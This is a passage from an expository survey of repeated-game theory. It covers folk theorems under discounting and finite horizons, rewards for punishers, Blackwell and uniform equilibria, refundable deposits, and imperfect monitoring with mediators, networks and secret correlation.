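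In other games, punishers may have to hurt themselves, and Rubinstein's solution of threatening them with ever longer punishments no longer works. Fudenberg and Maskin show this with their game of mild and harsh actions, in which a player who holds the other to 0 gets −2 per round and the target payoff is 1/2 for each player.

With δ = 0.99, three rounds of punishment are enough to deter a first deviation. To make a player carry out those three rounds, the other must threaten him with 18 rounds, and making the 18 rounds credible requires a threat of 187. No player would carry out a punishment that long, since even one who would otherwise get 0 forever accepts at most 22 rounds of −2 before returning to 1/2. The threat of 187 rounds is therefore empty, and so are the threats that depend on it. A higher δ allows a few more levels, but at every δ below 1 the sequence eventually requires a punishment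 too long for anyone to carry out.

In Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players, the players min-max each other for a fixed number of rounds after any deviation and then return to the main path. A deviation during those rounds restarts the punishment.

In the example, one round is enough. Both players get −1 when both are harsh, so from the start of the punishment, each player's discounted average is

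w = −(1 − δ) + δ/2.

A player who is mild when both should be harsh gets 0 in that round and faces the punishment in the next, which is worth δw to him. This is no better for him than being harsh as long as w is not negative, which holds whenever δ is at least 2/3. The same calculation applies to the rounds of the main path in which both should be harsh.

Punishing a deviation for a limited time and then returning to the main path sustains every feasible payoff vector that gives each player i strictly more than his minmax payoff v_i, provided both players are patient enough. A player cannot gain by deviating during the punishment, because he would get at most v_i in that period and would postpone the return to the main path. The punishment must be long enough to deter the first deviation but short enough that completing it is better than getting v_i forever.

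### Three players with the same interests

Three players may be unable to min-max each other at once. In another of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, each of three players chooses between two actions. Everyone gets 1 if all three choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing different actions, so v_i is 0 for each player. In a Nash equilibrium, patient players can sustain any common payoff above 0, up to 1.

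However, no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives a payoff below 1/4, whatever δ is. In any round, at least two of the three players' probabilities of choosing the first action lie on the same side of 1/2. If both are at least 1/2, the remaining player can match the other two with probability at least 1/4 by choosing the first action. If both are at most 1/2, the remaining player can do the same with the second action. So in every round, some player can get at least 1/4 immediately.

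Let w be the lowest subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff. In the equilibrium that yields it, some player can get at least 1/4 in the first round. Whatever happens afterwards is again a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so he gets at least w from then on. Since he must not gain by deviating,

w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw,

which simplifies to w ≥ 1/4. The players can reach this bound by tossing fair coins in every round.

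Without discounting, Aumann and Shapley's theorem applies to this game too, and every common payoff from 0 to 1 is a subgame-perfect equilibrium payoff. The set of equilibrium payoffs is therefore discontinuous at δ = 1. Punishers who hold a player to 0 also get 0, which lowers their overall payoff when the future is discounted. Later play cannot compensate them, because any reward for the punishers would equally reward the deviator.

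### Rewarding the punishers

Fudenberg and Maskin exclude such games by assuming that the feasible set has full dimension, meaning that with n players it contains an n-dimensional ball. One can then raise or lower each player's payoff separately.

Let x be a target that gives every player i strictly more than v_i. Choose an interior point r of F that gives every player i more than v_i but less than x_i. For each player j, also choose a reward vector that gives j only r_j and gives every other player i a bonus, r_i + ε. The players then follow three steps:

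1. Everyone follows the main path with payoff x until some player j deviates.
2. The others hold j to v_j for N rounds.
3. Everyone then follows a path that yields j's reward vector.

If somebody deviates in step 2 or 3, the players go back to step 2 with the new deviator as the target. They choose N so large that, for every player i,

N(r_i − v_i) > b_i − r_i,

where b_i is again player i's highest stage payoff. When δ is close to 1, a gain in one round is then smaller than the loss over N rounds of punishment. A player who deviates while the others are punishing him gets at most v_i in that round and has to start the N rounds again.

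A punisher may lose a lot during these N rounds, but N is fixed, so the rounds' weight in his average discounted payoff shrinks to zero as δ approaches 1. Afterwards he gets r_i + ε forever. If he refuses to punish, he becomes the next target and ends up with only r_i. For patient players, the permanent bonus of ε outweighs any temporary loss. The punishments need not escalate, because they depend only on who deviated last.

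### When such rewards are possible

This argument does not need full dimension. If three players always divide exactly one unit, their payoffs lie in a plane, so F has no interior, but it is still possible to treat the players differently. In *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994) require only that no two players have equivalent utilities. Two players' utilities are equivalent if multiplying one player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant gives the other's payoffs.

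Under this condition, each player can be assigned a feasible payoff vector that gives him less than any of the vectors assigned to the others. In the division game, these could be (0.2, 0.4, 0.4), (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Suppose the players want to share the unit equally, nobody can get more than 1 by deviating, and any two players can leave the third with nothing. Five rounds of punishment followed by the deviator's vector then deter deviations if δ is 0.95. A player who deviates while getting 0.2 per round gains at most 0.8 once, then loses 0.2 in each of five rounds. A player who refuses to punish gets at most 1 once, nothing for five rounds, and then 0.2 instead of 0.4 in every later round.

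Abreu and colleagues also show that the theorem fails without their condition in any game where no two players can be held to their lowest individually rational payoffs at the same time. Two players can always min-max each other simultaneously, so two-player games need no condition.

The hundred prisoners in the thermostat game have identical payoffs, but setting every dial to 100 punishes them all at once, so punishing a low dial with one round at 100 degrees also works with discounting. The most tempting deviation is to choose 30 during the punishment, which lowers the temperature by 0.7 degrees but makes the next round 100 degrees instead of 99. The rule therefore keeps the prisoners at 99 degrees whenever δ is at least 0.7.

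Wen's *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information* (1994) covers all games with equivalent utilities by replacing v_i with an effective min-max level. This level is the lowest value to which mixed actions can hold the highest payoff, on player i's scale, that player i, or any player with an equivalent utility, could obtain by a best reply. It is 1/4 in the three-player matching game and −99.3 in the thermostat game. Abreu and colleagues report that Wen proved that patient players can sustain exactly the feasible vectors above these levels in subgame-perfect equilibria.

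### One strategy for all high discount factors

In the theorems for discounted games, players can use a different strategy for each δ. Cavounidis and colleagues look for a single strategy profile that is an exact subgame-perfect equilibrium at every δ above some bound. They call it a Blackwell equilibrium, after David Blackwell's similar criterion for individual decisions. It is useful when players do not know precisely how long their interaction will last. It also suits players that represent groups, such as firms or countries, because all sufficiently patient members will agree that the strategy is optimal.

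Cooperating in the dilemma until somebody defects is a Blackwell equilibrium, since it is an equilibrium for every δ from 1/3 up. The difficulty arises when punishers have to randomise. Suppose that heads gives a punisher one unit more than tails in the current round, and that the others compensate her in the next round if she plays tails. To keep her indifferent, the extra payment has to be 1/δ, which is about 1.0101 if δ is 0.99. If δ is 0.98 instead, the same payment is worth only about 0.99 units to her and she always plays heads. If δ is 0.995, it is worth more than one unit and she always plays tails.

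Spreading the compensation over many rounds does not help. Suppose a player mixes between actions a and a′. Let d_0 be the difference between his expected payoffs from the two actions in the current round, and let d_k be the resulting difference k rounds later. He is indifferent only if

d_0 + d_1δ + d_2δ² + d_3δ³ + … = 0.

In a Blackwell equilibrium, the strategies and hence all the d_k are the same for every high δ, so this equation must hold on an interval of discount factors. Since payoffs are bounded, the left-hand side is a power series that converges for all δ between −1 and 1, so it is analytic there. An analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. Setting δ = 0 gives d_0 = 0, so the player must be indifferent between a and a′ within the current round.

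This restricts the available punishments. Cavounidis and colleagues illustrate the effect with the following game.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: T** | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| **Player 1: B** | (0, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

Player 2 can hold player 1 to 1/2 by playing L and R with equal probability, but R always gives her more than L, so she is never indifferent between them. She is indifferent between L and M, which both give her 0, and playing them with probabilities 3/4 and 1/4 gives player 1 a payoff of 3/4 from either action. With a pure action, she can only hold him to 1, which is also his payoff in the stage game's only equilibrium. Player 1's punishment level is therefore 1/2 in the ordinary folk theorem, 3/4 for Blackwell equilibria and 1 for Friedman's threat. Blackwell equilibria can sustain about 69% of the feasible and individually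 rational payoffs in this game, measured by area, and Friedman's threat about 44%.

Cavounidis and colleagues prove a folk theorem with these higher levels in place of v_i. If the feasible vectors that give every player strictly more than his new level form a set of full dimension, each of them is a Blackwell equilibrium payoff at every sufficiently high δ. The proof again uses strategies that punish a deviator for a fixed time and then reward the punishers. During the punishment, players ignore which of the permitted actions a punisher chose, since none of them gave him an advantage. Unlike Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem, this one requires full dimension even for two players.

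The higher level results from combining exact optimality with credible threats. In a Nash equilibrium, the indifference condition applies only after histories that the equilibrium can produce. Players can therefore still threaten to hold a deviator to v_i, even if one strategy profile must work for all high discount factors.

Uniform equilibrium also uses one profile for all patient players, and it keeps v_i because it requires only approximate optimality. In the example, player 2 gains at most 1.5 units per round on average if she always plays R instead of tossing her coin. Over ten rounds of punishment, this adds at most 0.015 to her discounted average when δ is 0.999. Player 1's punishment level is 3/4 if player 2 would exploit even so small a gain, and 1/2 if she would not.

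Cavounidis and colleagues argue that game theorists should not give up discounting just because they do not know the exact δ, since impatience is realistic. This objection is weaker against uniform equilibrium than against criteria that depend only on the limit, because a uniform equilibrium is still an approximate equilibrium at every δ close enough to 1.

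## What changes when the last round is known

Suppose the two players in the dilemma know that they will play exactly 100 rounds. Cooperating until somebody defects is a uniform equilibrium with payoff (3, 3), so it is an approximate equilibrium of every long finite repetition. This seems to contradict a second result, that every exact Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game pays (1, 1), even with a million rounds.

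### Why repetition adds nothing to the dilemma

Sorin proved that exact equilibria fail in this way in a whole class of games:

**Proposition.** If the vector of min-max levels is the only equilibrium payoff of the stage game, it is also the only Nash equilibrium payoff of every finite repetition.

To prove this, take a Nash equilibrium of the T-round game and consider only the histories that it can produce. In the last round the players must play an equilibrium of the stage game, because nothing follows, so each player i expects v_i. Now suppose that in some earlier round the expected payoffs differ from the min-max levels, and take the latest such round. The players are not playing a stage-game equilibrium in that round, so some player i can get more by deviating. Without deviating, he would have expected v_i in each later round, and he can still secure that by best-replying. The deviation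 therefore raises his total payoff, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium.

The usual argument for the dilemma is backward induction. Both players defect in the last round whatever has happened before. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect then too, and so on back to the first round. This argument covers only subgame-perfect equilibria, not Nash equilibria that rely on empty threats. In the dilemma, even empty threats cannot sustain cooperation, because they cannot push a player's payoff below 1, and he gets no more than that at the end anyway.

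One of Sorin's examples shows how much the difference matters.

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | (1, 0) | (2, 2) |
| **Player 1: bottom** | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

Top and right are dominant, so (2, 2) is the only equilibrium payoff of the stage game and, by backward induction, the only subgame-perfect payoff of any finite repetition. But both min-max levels are 1. In the two-round game, the players can choose bottom and left first and then top and right, which gives each an average of 1. If player 1 plays top in the first round, he gains one unit, but player 2 then plays left in the second, which lowers his payoff by one unit. Player 1 can deter player 2 in the same way by threatening to play bottom in the second round. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, although player 2 would get 0 instead of 2 by carrying out her threat against top.

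Dominant actions are therefore not the reason repetition fails in the dilemma. Repetition can also fail in short games but work in longer ones. If we replace the payoffs 1 and 2 in the table with 10 and 11, repetition adds nothing for ten rounds, but an eleventh round makes (10, 10) an equilibrium payoff.

### One unit in a hundred rounds

The two results are compatible because a uniform equilibrium allows the small gain from defecting in the last round (0.01 per round when T is 100), while an exact equilibrium does not.

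Once both players expect defection in round 100, either can gain one unit by defecting in round 99, and the same is then true of round 98. Each earlier defection gains a player only one unit, but if the argument is repeated back to round 1, both players defect throughout and get a total of 100 each instead of 300. Players who ignore a gain of one unit don't defect in round 100, so they have no reason to start defecting in earlier rounds.

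Roy Radner introduced this kind of tolerance to explain collusion among firms. *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives*, which first appeared in 1980, studies firms that are content to come close to their best replies. A cartel can survive for any given part of the industry's life if that life is long enough relative to the number of firms. When there are many firms relative to the industry's lifetime, all the approximate equilibria are close to perfect competition.

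Radner's condition also applies after every history, to the average over the rounds that remain. One extra unit in the last round is then a large gain, because the average covers only that round. Sorin shows that the players can still meet the condition by defecting in at least the last 1/ε rounds. With ε = 0.01, they stop cooperating 100 rounds before the end. In a game of 10,000 rounds, they still average 2.98 per round.

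A small average loss may not really be small, since an average of 0.01 over a million rounds adds up to 10,000 units. One could limit the total loss instead, but near the end even a modest total may be large compared with what is left. Benoît and Krishna (1998), in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, therefore impose both limits. They find that patient players can still approximate all the usual payoffs, even though the limit on the total loss does not grow with the length of the game.

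### Good equilibria as a final reward

Players who optimise exactly can also cooperate in some finite games. In the dilemma with the extra action P, which holds the other player to 0 but gives the punisher −1, neither player would choose P if they played only once. Mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of the stage game, but it now gives each player one unit more than the min-max level. The players can cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, and if anyone deviates earlier, the other plays P until the end. A player who defects in round 99 gains one unit but loses one in round 100, so there is no net gain. The threat of P therefore lets the players average 2.98.

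Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna generalised this in 1987:

**Theorem.** If for each player i the stage game has an equilibrium e(i) that pays him more than v_i, then the set of Nash equilibrium payoffs of the T-round game converges to the set of feasible and individually rational payoff vectors as T grows.

In Sorin's outline of the proof, the game has two phases. In the long first phase, the players follow a cycle whose average payoffs are close to the target and exceed v_i for every player i. In the final phase, they play e(1), e(2), ..., e(n) in order and repeat this list R times. If player i leaves the cycle in the first phase, the others hold him to v_i until the end of the game. For each repetition of the list in the final phase, he then loses at least the difference between his payoff in e(i) and v_i, because every equilibrium gives him at least v_i.

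The players choose R so large that this loss exceeds any gain from leaving the cycle. Nobody wants to deviate in the final phase, since every round of it is an equilibrium of the stage game. R does not depend on T, so the final phase has almost no effect on the average payoffs in a long game.

Sorin reports that with two players, either the min-max vector is the only equilibrium payoff of the stage game and repetition adds nothing, or the equilibrium payoffs converge to the full set of feasible, individually rational payoffs. With more players, some may have something to lose in the final rounds while others do not. González-Díaz (2006), in *Finitely repeated games*, characterised the payoffs that Nash equilibria can approximate in the general case.

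### When the threats must be credible

The threat to play P is not credible in a finitely repeated game, because in the last round the punisher would rather defect. By backward induction, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is defection in every round. This argument does not apply to the infinitely repeated game, which has no last round to start from.

Late threats are credible only if the stage game has at least two equilibria, so that the players can choose between them according to what has happened. If we replace P with an action Q that gives both players 0 if both choose it and −1 if only one does, then both playing Q is an equilibrium. The players can cooperate for 99 rounds and then both defect as a reward, but switch to Q for the rest of the game if anyone deviates. The numbers are the same as before, but now nobody can gain by abandoning the punishment.

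Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved the general theorem for subgame-perfect equilibria. It requires that each player have two stage-game equilibria that give him different payoffs and, with three or more players, that the feasible set have full dimension. Near the end, the players punish a deviator by switching to his worse equilibrium. Earlier, they can min-max him and then reward the punishers, as they do under discounting, where the dimension condition serves the same purpose.

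*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem* (Smith, 1995) showed that not every player needs two equilibrium payoffs from the start. In its three-player example, players 1 and 2 get 2 in every equilibrium of the stage game, but player 3 can get either 2 or 3. The other players can use this difference to make player 3 choose an action he dislikes for several rounds. While he does so, player 2's equilibrium payoff is 1 instead of 2, so she now has something to lose as well. When players 2 and 3 both choose actions they dislike, the most player 1 can get falls from 2 to 0, so he can be threatened too. Without discounting, player 2 has more than one possible payoff only if the game lasts at least five rounds, and player 1 only if it lasts at least 19.

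If no such chain reaches a player, he gets his one-shot equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game is. Demeze-Jouatsa later found that the strategies in Smith's proof are not subgame-perfect, but gave another proof of the result. Contrary to Smith's remark, the same condition is not necessary for the theorem on Nash equilibria. Sorin's two-round example shows this, because its stage game has only one equilibrium payoff and repetition adds another.

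### Finite or infinite

A long relationship that will certainly end could be modelled as a finite or an infinite repeated game. Ariel Rubinstein argued in 1991 for the infinite model, on the grounds that people generally perceive even short repeated games as infinite. Benoît and Krishna find it strange that otherwise rational players would see a 20-round prisoner's dilemma as infinite. They add that the infinite model offers no particular explanation for how people typically play near the end.

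Critics of uniform equilibrium are right about the last few rounds, which it is not designed to predict. For average payoffs over a long relationship, it is a better guide than the exact result for the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, because that result depends on a very strong assumption. Both players must know the length of the game, know that the other knows it, and so on. Each further round of backward induction requires another layer of this knowledge.

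Sorin describes what happens if the layers of knowledge about each other's knowledge stop at some point. If both players know the length and nine further layers hold, they will defect in the last ten rounds, but in an example by Neyman they can cooperate in all earlier ones. In *Cooperation in Repeated Games when the Number of Stages is Not Commonly Known*, Neyman (1999) proved that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge is enough to approximate any feasible and individually rational payoff vector of any stage game. This can hold even when the players know the length to within a fixed number of rounds.

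*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* reports a 2012 experiment that created such doubts by telling one player the true number of rounds and the other a number that was five too low. A player who is told 20 knows that the game lasts 20 or 25 rounds, but if it lasts 25, the other player was told 25 and must consider 30 possible. Cooperation until the second-to-last round is then a subgame-perfect outcome, and many players did cooperate. Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, similarly finds that partners who each privately know a latest possible end date can cooperate even when their dates are very strongly correlated.

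An infinite horizon does not guarantee cooperation either. Benoît and Krishna give an example in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 0, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets −3. The discount factor falls over time towards 1/2. It can fall so slowly that the players are patient enough to cooperate for the first 1600 rounds, but they eventually become too impatient, and expecting that later defection makes them defect in every earlier round too. If a lone defector gets only 4, players who start patient enough can sustain every feasible and individually rational payoff.

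Benoît and Krishna conclude that what matters is whether players still have enough to lose late in the game, not whether the game is finite. In some games very little is enough. The two firms from the earlier example each produce 4 units and earn 16 in the one-shot equilibrium. Suppose each will receive a bonus of 0.01 after the last round if it has kept to their agreement. Each can then produce 3.94 units in the last round, because a firm would gain less than 0.01 by producing more. Cutting output to this level raises each firm's profit by 0.23, so each has more to lose by breaking the agreement in the round before. They can produce 3.68 units in that round, 3.24 in the one before it, and in all earlier rounds the 3 units that maximise their joint profit.

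### Deposits

In the dilemma, the players must have at least one unit at stake in the last round. *Refundable Deposits* (Salizzoni, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2026) lets them provide this stake themselves. After each round, a player may pay a deposit to a neutral intermediary, who returns the money at the end of the game but keeps the deposits of the first player to deviate.

Two rounds are enough in the running example. Each player cooperates, deposits one unit after the first round, cooperates again and gets the unit back. A player who defects in the second round gains one unit but loses the one-unit deposit. A player who defects in the first round and pays no deposit gets 4 + δ, because both then defect in the second. Following the plan gives him 2 + 4δ, which is at least as much if δ is 2/3 or more. The deposit costs him only the delay in getting it back, which is worth 0.01 when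 δ is 0.99.

In general, the mechanism lets patient players approximate every feasible payoff vector that gives each of them more than his worst equilibrium payoff in the stage game. In a long game, they can build up the stake from small payments. Salizzoni and colleagues also show how to calculate the cheapest schedule, which collects the deposits as late as possible.

The players no longer need to commit to anything, but the intermediary must observe their actions and follow the refund rule. This brings back some of the outside enforcement that the folk theorem was supposed to make unnecessary, although the intermediary enforces only a small payment instead of the whole agreement.

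An older proposal by Benoît and Krishna requires less of the intermediary. The players pay into a joint account before the game, and afterwards each announces how to divide it. They get the money only if their announcements agree. Agreeing on any division is an equilibrium, so they can split the money equally if both cooperated and give a deviator nothing, without the intermediary needing to know who cheated. This method can also sustain payoffs below those of the one-shot equilibrium, down to the usual punishment levels. The advantage of the 2026 mechanism is that players can pay in instalments and each wants to make every payment when it is due.

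## What changes when actions are not fully observed

Players can only punish a deviation they see, just as an intermediary who holds deposits can only penalise a deviation he sees. The proof of the folk theorem relies on perfect monitoring in three ways. Everyone notices a deviation in the round it happens, everyone knows who deviated, and the deviator knows as much about past play as the punishers, so their random draws are independent given what he knows.

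In the general model, each player gets a signal after each round instead of seeing the others' actions. The actions determine the signals' probabilities, and players may not learn their own payoffs. Renault and Tomala identify five obstacles to extending the proof to this model. The other players may not notice a deviation. A player may follow the plan only because doing so gives him information. Some players may notice a deviation that others miss. All may notice a deviation without knowing who deviated. Finally, the signals may let punishers correlate their actions in secret.

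### Deviations that nobody notices

Suppose the players in the dilemma never learn anything about each other's actions. If player 1 defects in a round in which he should cooperate, he gains one unit and player 2 cannot react. In a uniform equilibrium, the share of rounds in which either player cooperates must therefore tend to zero, and the only equilibrium payoff is (1, 1).

A player may lose information by deviating, even if the others cannot see the deviation. In an example by Renault and Tomala, player 1 sees nothing, but whenever player 2 cooperates, she learns player 1's action. She can still defect in every round without being punished, and player 1 will not cooperate alone, so (1, 1) is again the only equilibrium payoff.

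A mediator who sends private recommendations and collects private reports can sustain (3, 3) in this game. He always recommends cooperation to player 2. In round t, he recommends defection to player 1 with probability 1/√t and cooperation otherwise, and then asks player 2 what player 1 did. If her report does not match his recommendation, he recommends mutual defection forever.

Player 2 knows the right answer only if she cooperates. If she defects, she has to guess, and even the guess that player 1 cooperated is wrong with probability 1/√t in round t. The probability that she gets away with more than z defections in T rounds is at most e^(−z/√T). In 100 million rounds, the probability of getting away with more than a million is below e^(−100), and a million defections would raise her average payoff by only 0.01. The mediator recommends defection to player 1 so rarely that the average payoffs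 still converge to (3, 3).

### Lehrer's theorems

Ehud Lehrer turned this observation into a general condition around 1990. Suppose the signals are not random. Player i can safely replace an action a by another action b if two conditions hold:

- **Undetectable:** whatever the others do, they get the same signals after b as after a.
- **At least as informative:** whenever a would let player i tell two combinations of the others' actions apart, b does too.

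A player who makes such a replacement can continue exactly as if he had played a, because he can work out which signal he would have received. An equilibrium must therefore make the replacement unprofitable. Let p(a, a_−i) be the long-run share of rounds in which player i should play a and the others play a_−i. For every safe replacement b,

Σ p(a, a_−i) g_i(a, a_−i) ≥ Σ p(a, a_−i) g_i(b, a_−i),

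where both sums run over the others' actions a_−i.

When neither player in the dilemma learns anything about the other's action, defecting is a safe replacement for cooperating, so the condition leaves only mutual defection. If cooperating lets player 2 see player 1's action, defecting is not safe for either player, because player 2 would lose that information and player 1 would risk detection.

Lehrer's theorem of 1992 covers two-player games with deterministic signals in which each player has some action that reveals something about the other's action. It characterises the payoffs of uniform correlated equilibria, in which a device may send each player a private signal once, before the game. These payoffs are exactly the individually rational vectors that the players can obtain from shares satisfying the condition. Hillas and Liu later extended the theorem to random signals.

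The requirement that each player can learn something is essential. For example, when player 1 sees nothing, the condition permits the payoffs (3, 3), but a device that sends signals only before the game cannot stop player 2 from defecting.

For Nash equilibria without any device, Lehrer solved the case of semi-standard information, with any number of players. Each player's actions are divided into classes, and after each round everyone sees the class of every action played but not the action itself. A deviation is undetectable if it stays within the class, and the punishment level is still v_i. The uniform equilibrium payoffs are the individually rational points in the convex hull of the payoffs from independent mixed actions at which no player can gain by switching within a class.

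For example, suppose the players in the dilemma with the extra action P can recognise P but cannot distinguish C from D. Each can still use P to hold the other to 0, but they can no longer sustain cooperation, because either can defect without being noticed. The equilibrium payoffs form a quadrilateral with corners (0, 0), (1/2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1/2). Its area is 1/2, compared with 12 under perfect monitoring. Repetition still adds equilibria, but each is worse than mutual defection for at least one player and better for neither.

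### News that has to travel

Suppose three players stand in a row and see only their neighbours' actions. If player 1 deviates, player 3 can learn of it only from player 2, who may hide the deviation or invent one. If four players form a circle, both neighbours of a deviator see what he did, and the news can reach the fourth player through either of them, so no single player can suppress it.

In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, Benso (2025) studies discounted games in which players see their neighbours' actions and can send them free messages. If the network is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected when any single player is removed, patient players can sustain every feasible payoff vector that gives each player i more than v_i, provided these vectors form a set of full dimension. Renault and Tomala had already shown that the folk theorem fails for some payoff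 functions when the network is not 2-connected.

After a deviation, Benso's players first spread the deviator's name, then punish him, and finally reward the punishers. Because a player might invent a deviation to collect the reward, each message carries a random number, and a player who catches a neighbour lying passes on the number from the false message. With ten players in a circle, the protocol runs for seven blocks of 17 rounds, or 119 rounds. Sufficiently patient players can tolerate this delay.

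The equilibria are perfect Bayesian equilibria, which extend subgame perfection to players with different information. The theorem therefore deals with credible threats as well as detection, but it does not describe uniform equilibria of games without messages, where players have to pass on the news through their actions.

### Two suspects

Even if everyone knows that somebody has deviated, they may not know whom to punish. In the following game, based on an example by Renault and Tomala, player 1 chooses T or B, player 2 chooses L or R, and player 3 chooses W, M or E. The table shows the payoffs of players 1 and 2. Player 3 always gets 0.

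| Player 3's action | T, L | T, R | B, L | B, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | (0, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |
| **M** | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| **E** | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Player 3 can hold player 1's payoff to 0 by playing M and player 2's to 0 by playing E, so under perfect monitoring every feasible vector is an equilibrium payoff. Suppose instead that players 1 and 2 see each other's actions, player 3 sees nothing, and a mediator collects reports. The mediator recommends T to player 1 and L to player 2, but player 1 reports that player 2 played R, and player 2 reports that player 1 played B. Either player 1 deviated and lied about player 2, or player 2 deviated and lied about player 1.

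Suppose player 3 responds by playing W, M and E in shares w, m and e. Player 1 gets at least w + 2e if he is the deviator, and player 2 gets at least w + 2m if she is. These two amounts add up to 2, so no response can deter both players unless the equilibrium gives them a total of at least 2. This restriction removes 4/9 of the feasible set by area.

The restriction depends on the payoff criterion. If deviators care only about the lower limit of their averages, player 3 can alternate between M and E in ever longer blocks, so that each suspect's average keeps returning to nearly 0. Uniform equilibrium excludes this because at many horizons one of the suspects has a high average payoff. Under perfect monitoring, the two criteria give the same equilibrium payoffs.

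### An upper bound for all Nash equilibria

Renault and Tomala characterised the payoffs that players can sustain with such a mediator for any number of players and any signals:

**Theorem.** A payoff vector x is a communication equilibrium payoff if and only if it is jointly rational and the players can obtain it from outcome shares that leave no profitable undetectable deviation.

A deviation may now include false reports, and it is undetectable if the mediator receives every combination of reports with the same probability as before. Joint rationality extends individual rationality to groups of suspects. Give the players nonnegative weights q_i that add up to 1. Consider deviations by the players with positive weight that all produce the same reports, so that the mediator cannot tell which of them deviated. Let l(q) be the lowest weighted sum of payoffs to which he can hold these players.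 Then x must satisfy

Σ q_i x_i ≥ l(q)

for every choice of weights. If one player has all the weight, l(q) is his correlated min-max level w_i. In the game with two suspects, weights of 1/2 each give l(q) = 1, which is the requirement that their payoffs total at least 2.

Since players can always ignore the mediator, every Nash equilibrium payoff belongs to this set, whether the game is finite, discounted or infinite. In 2011, Renault and Tomala called it the tightest upper bound known for all signals, but it can be very loose. In the dilemma where only player 2 can learn anything, the bound is the quadrilateral from (1, 1) to (3, 3), but without a mediator the players can sustain only (1, 1).

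### Secrets that the punished player cannot see

In the duenna game, the lovers can hold the duenna's payoff to −1/4 if they randomise independently and to −1/2 if they share a secret coin toss. Suppose the lovers see all past actions, but the duenna learns only where the second lover went.

The lovers can then create secrets themselves. In odd rounds, each independently tosses a coin to choose where to go. In even rounds, both go where the first lover went in the round before, which the duenna does not know. They meet without her a quarter of the time in odd rounds and half of the time in even rounds, so her average payoff is −3/8. Each secret works only once, because the second lover reveals it by acting on it.

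Gossner and Tomala (2007), in *Secret Correlation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, found the best trade-off between using secrets and creating new ones. They measure secrets by entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty in a random choice. A choice with probabilities x and 1 − x has an entropy of

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

bits, so a fair coin toss has one bit.

Suppose that in each round a shared secret bit selects a place, and each lover independently goes to the other place with probability x. These departures give the lovers 2H(x) bits of new shared randomness. The duenna learns one bit per round, since the second lover's location looks like a fair coin toss to her. Over long blocks, the lovers can convert what she has not learned into new secrets. They can continue forever if 2H(x) is at least 1, and the smallest such x is about 0.11. At this x, they choose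 the same place with probability x² + (1 − x)², or about 80%, and the duenna misses them half of those times. Her punishment level is therefore about −0.40, slightly lower than −3/8.

In general, the punishment level is the solution of a one-round optimisation problem in which entropy limits how much the punishers can correlate. Gossner and Tomala assume that the punishers all have the same information, including everything the target sees, and that the target's action does not affect the target's own signal. Valizadeh and Gohari (2017), in *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy*, show that punishers who see all the actions do just as well without seeing the target's signal. Their proof uses random hashing, a technique from information theory for extracting bits about which an observer knows almost nothing.

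Players can sometimes correlate their actions secretly even when monitoring is almost perfect. Gossner and Hörner describe signals that nearly always identify the actions correctly but come in two equally likely versions for the lovers. Both lovers get the same version, and the duenna doesn't know which. The lovers can use it as a hidden coin toss to hold her payoff close to −1/2, however rarely the signals are wrong.

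The level remains v_i for every payoff function if player i always regards the others' actions as independent, possibly after ignoring some of his information. If the monitoring nearly satisfies this condition, the level is close to v_i. The level therefore depends on whether the other players have common information that player i lacks, as well as on how accurately everyone observes the actions.

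Shared information can also make both players better off. In the following game, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each action with probability 1/3, which gives each player his min-max level of 1.

| | Player 2: left | Player 2: centre | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| **Player 1: middle** | (1, 2) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |
| **Player 1: bottom** | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 0) |

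Under perfect monitoring, repeating the game finitely many times adds no equilibrium payoffs. This changes if the players learn only whether they both got 0. Over two rounds, they can then, in equilibrium, randomise in the first and repeat their actions in the second, randomising again only if both got 0. For example, if player 1 played top and they did not both get 0, he knows that player 2 will play centre or right with equal probability, so repeating top gives him an expected 3/2, more than any other action. Each player averages 7/6 per round. If they had seen each other's actions, one of them would have wanted to switch. Renault and Tomala also prove that no signals can produce cooperation in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma.

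### Punishment after a statistical test

When signals or actions are random, a deviation may change only how often the other players see each signal or action. Capitaine and colleagues work out how long players need to detect such a change. In their work, players test for it, and if a test fails, they revert to a stage-game equilibrium forever.

The continuous test gives each player a score that starts at 1. After every round, the players estimate from earlier rounds how likely his latest action was, divide this by the agreed probability, and multiply his score by the result. If he follows the agreement, his expected score never rises, and the probability that it ever reaches a threshold s is at most 1/s. With two players, a threshold of 200 keeps the total risk of a false alarm to at most 1%, even over infinitely many rounds.

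Suppose a player should toss a fair coin but always shows heads. If the players estimate the probability of heads as (heads so far + 1)/(rounds so far + 2), his score after n rounds is 2^n/(n + 1), which first exceeds 200 after 12 rounds. Smaller deviations take much longer to detect, so deterring them requires more patience. The test can also miss a player who deviates after a long period of honest play, because his old actions keep the estimate close to the agreed probability.

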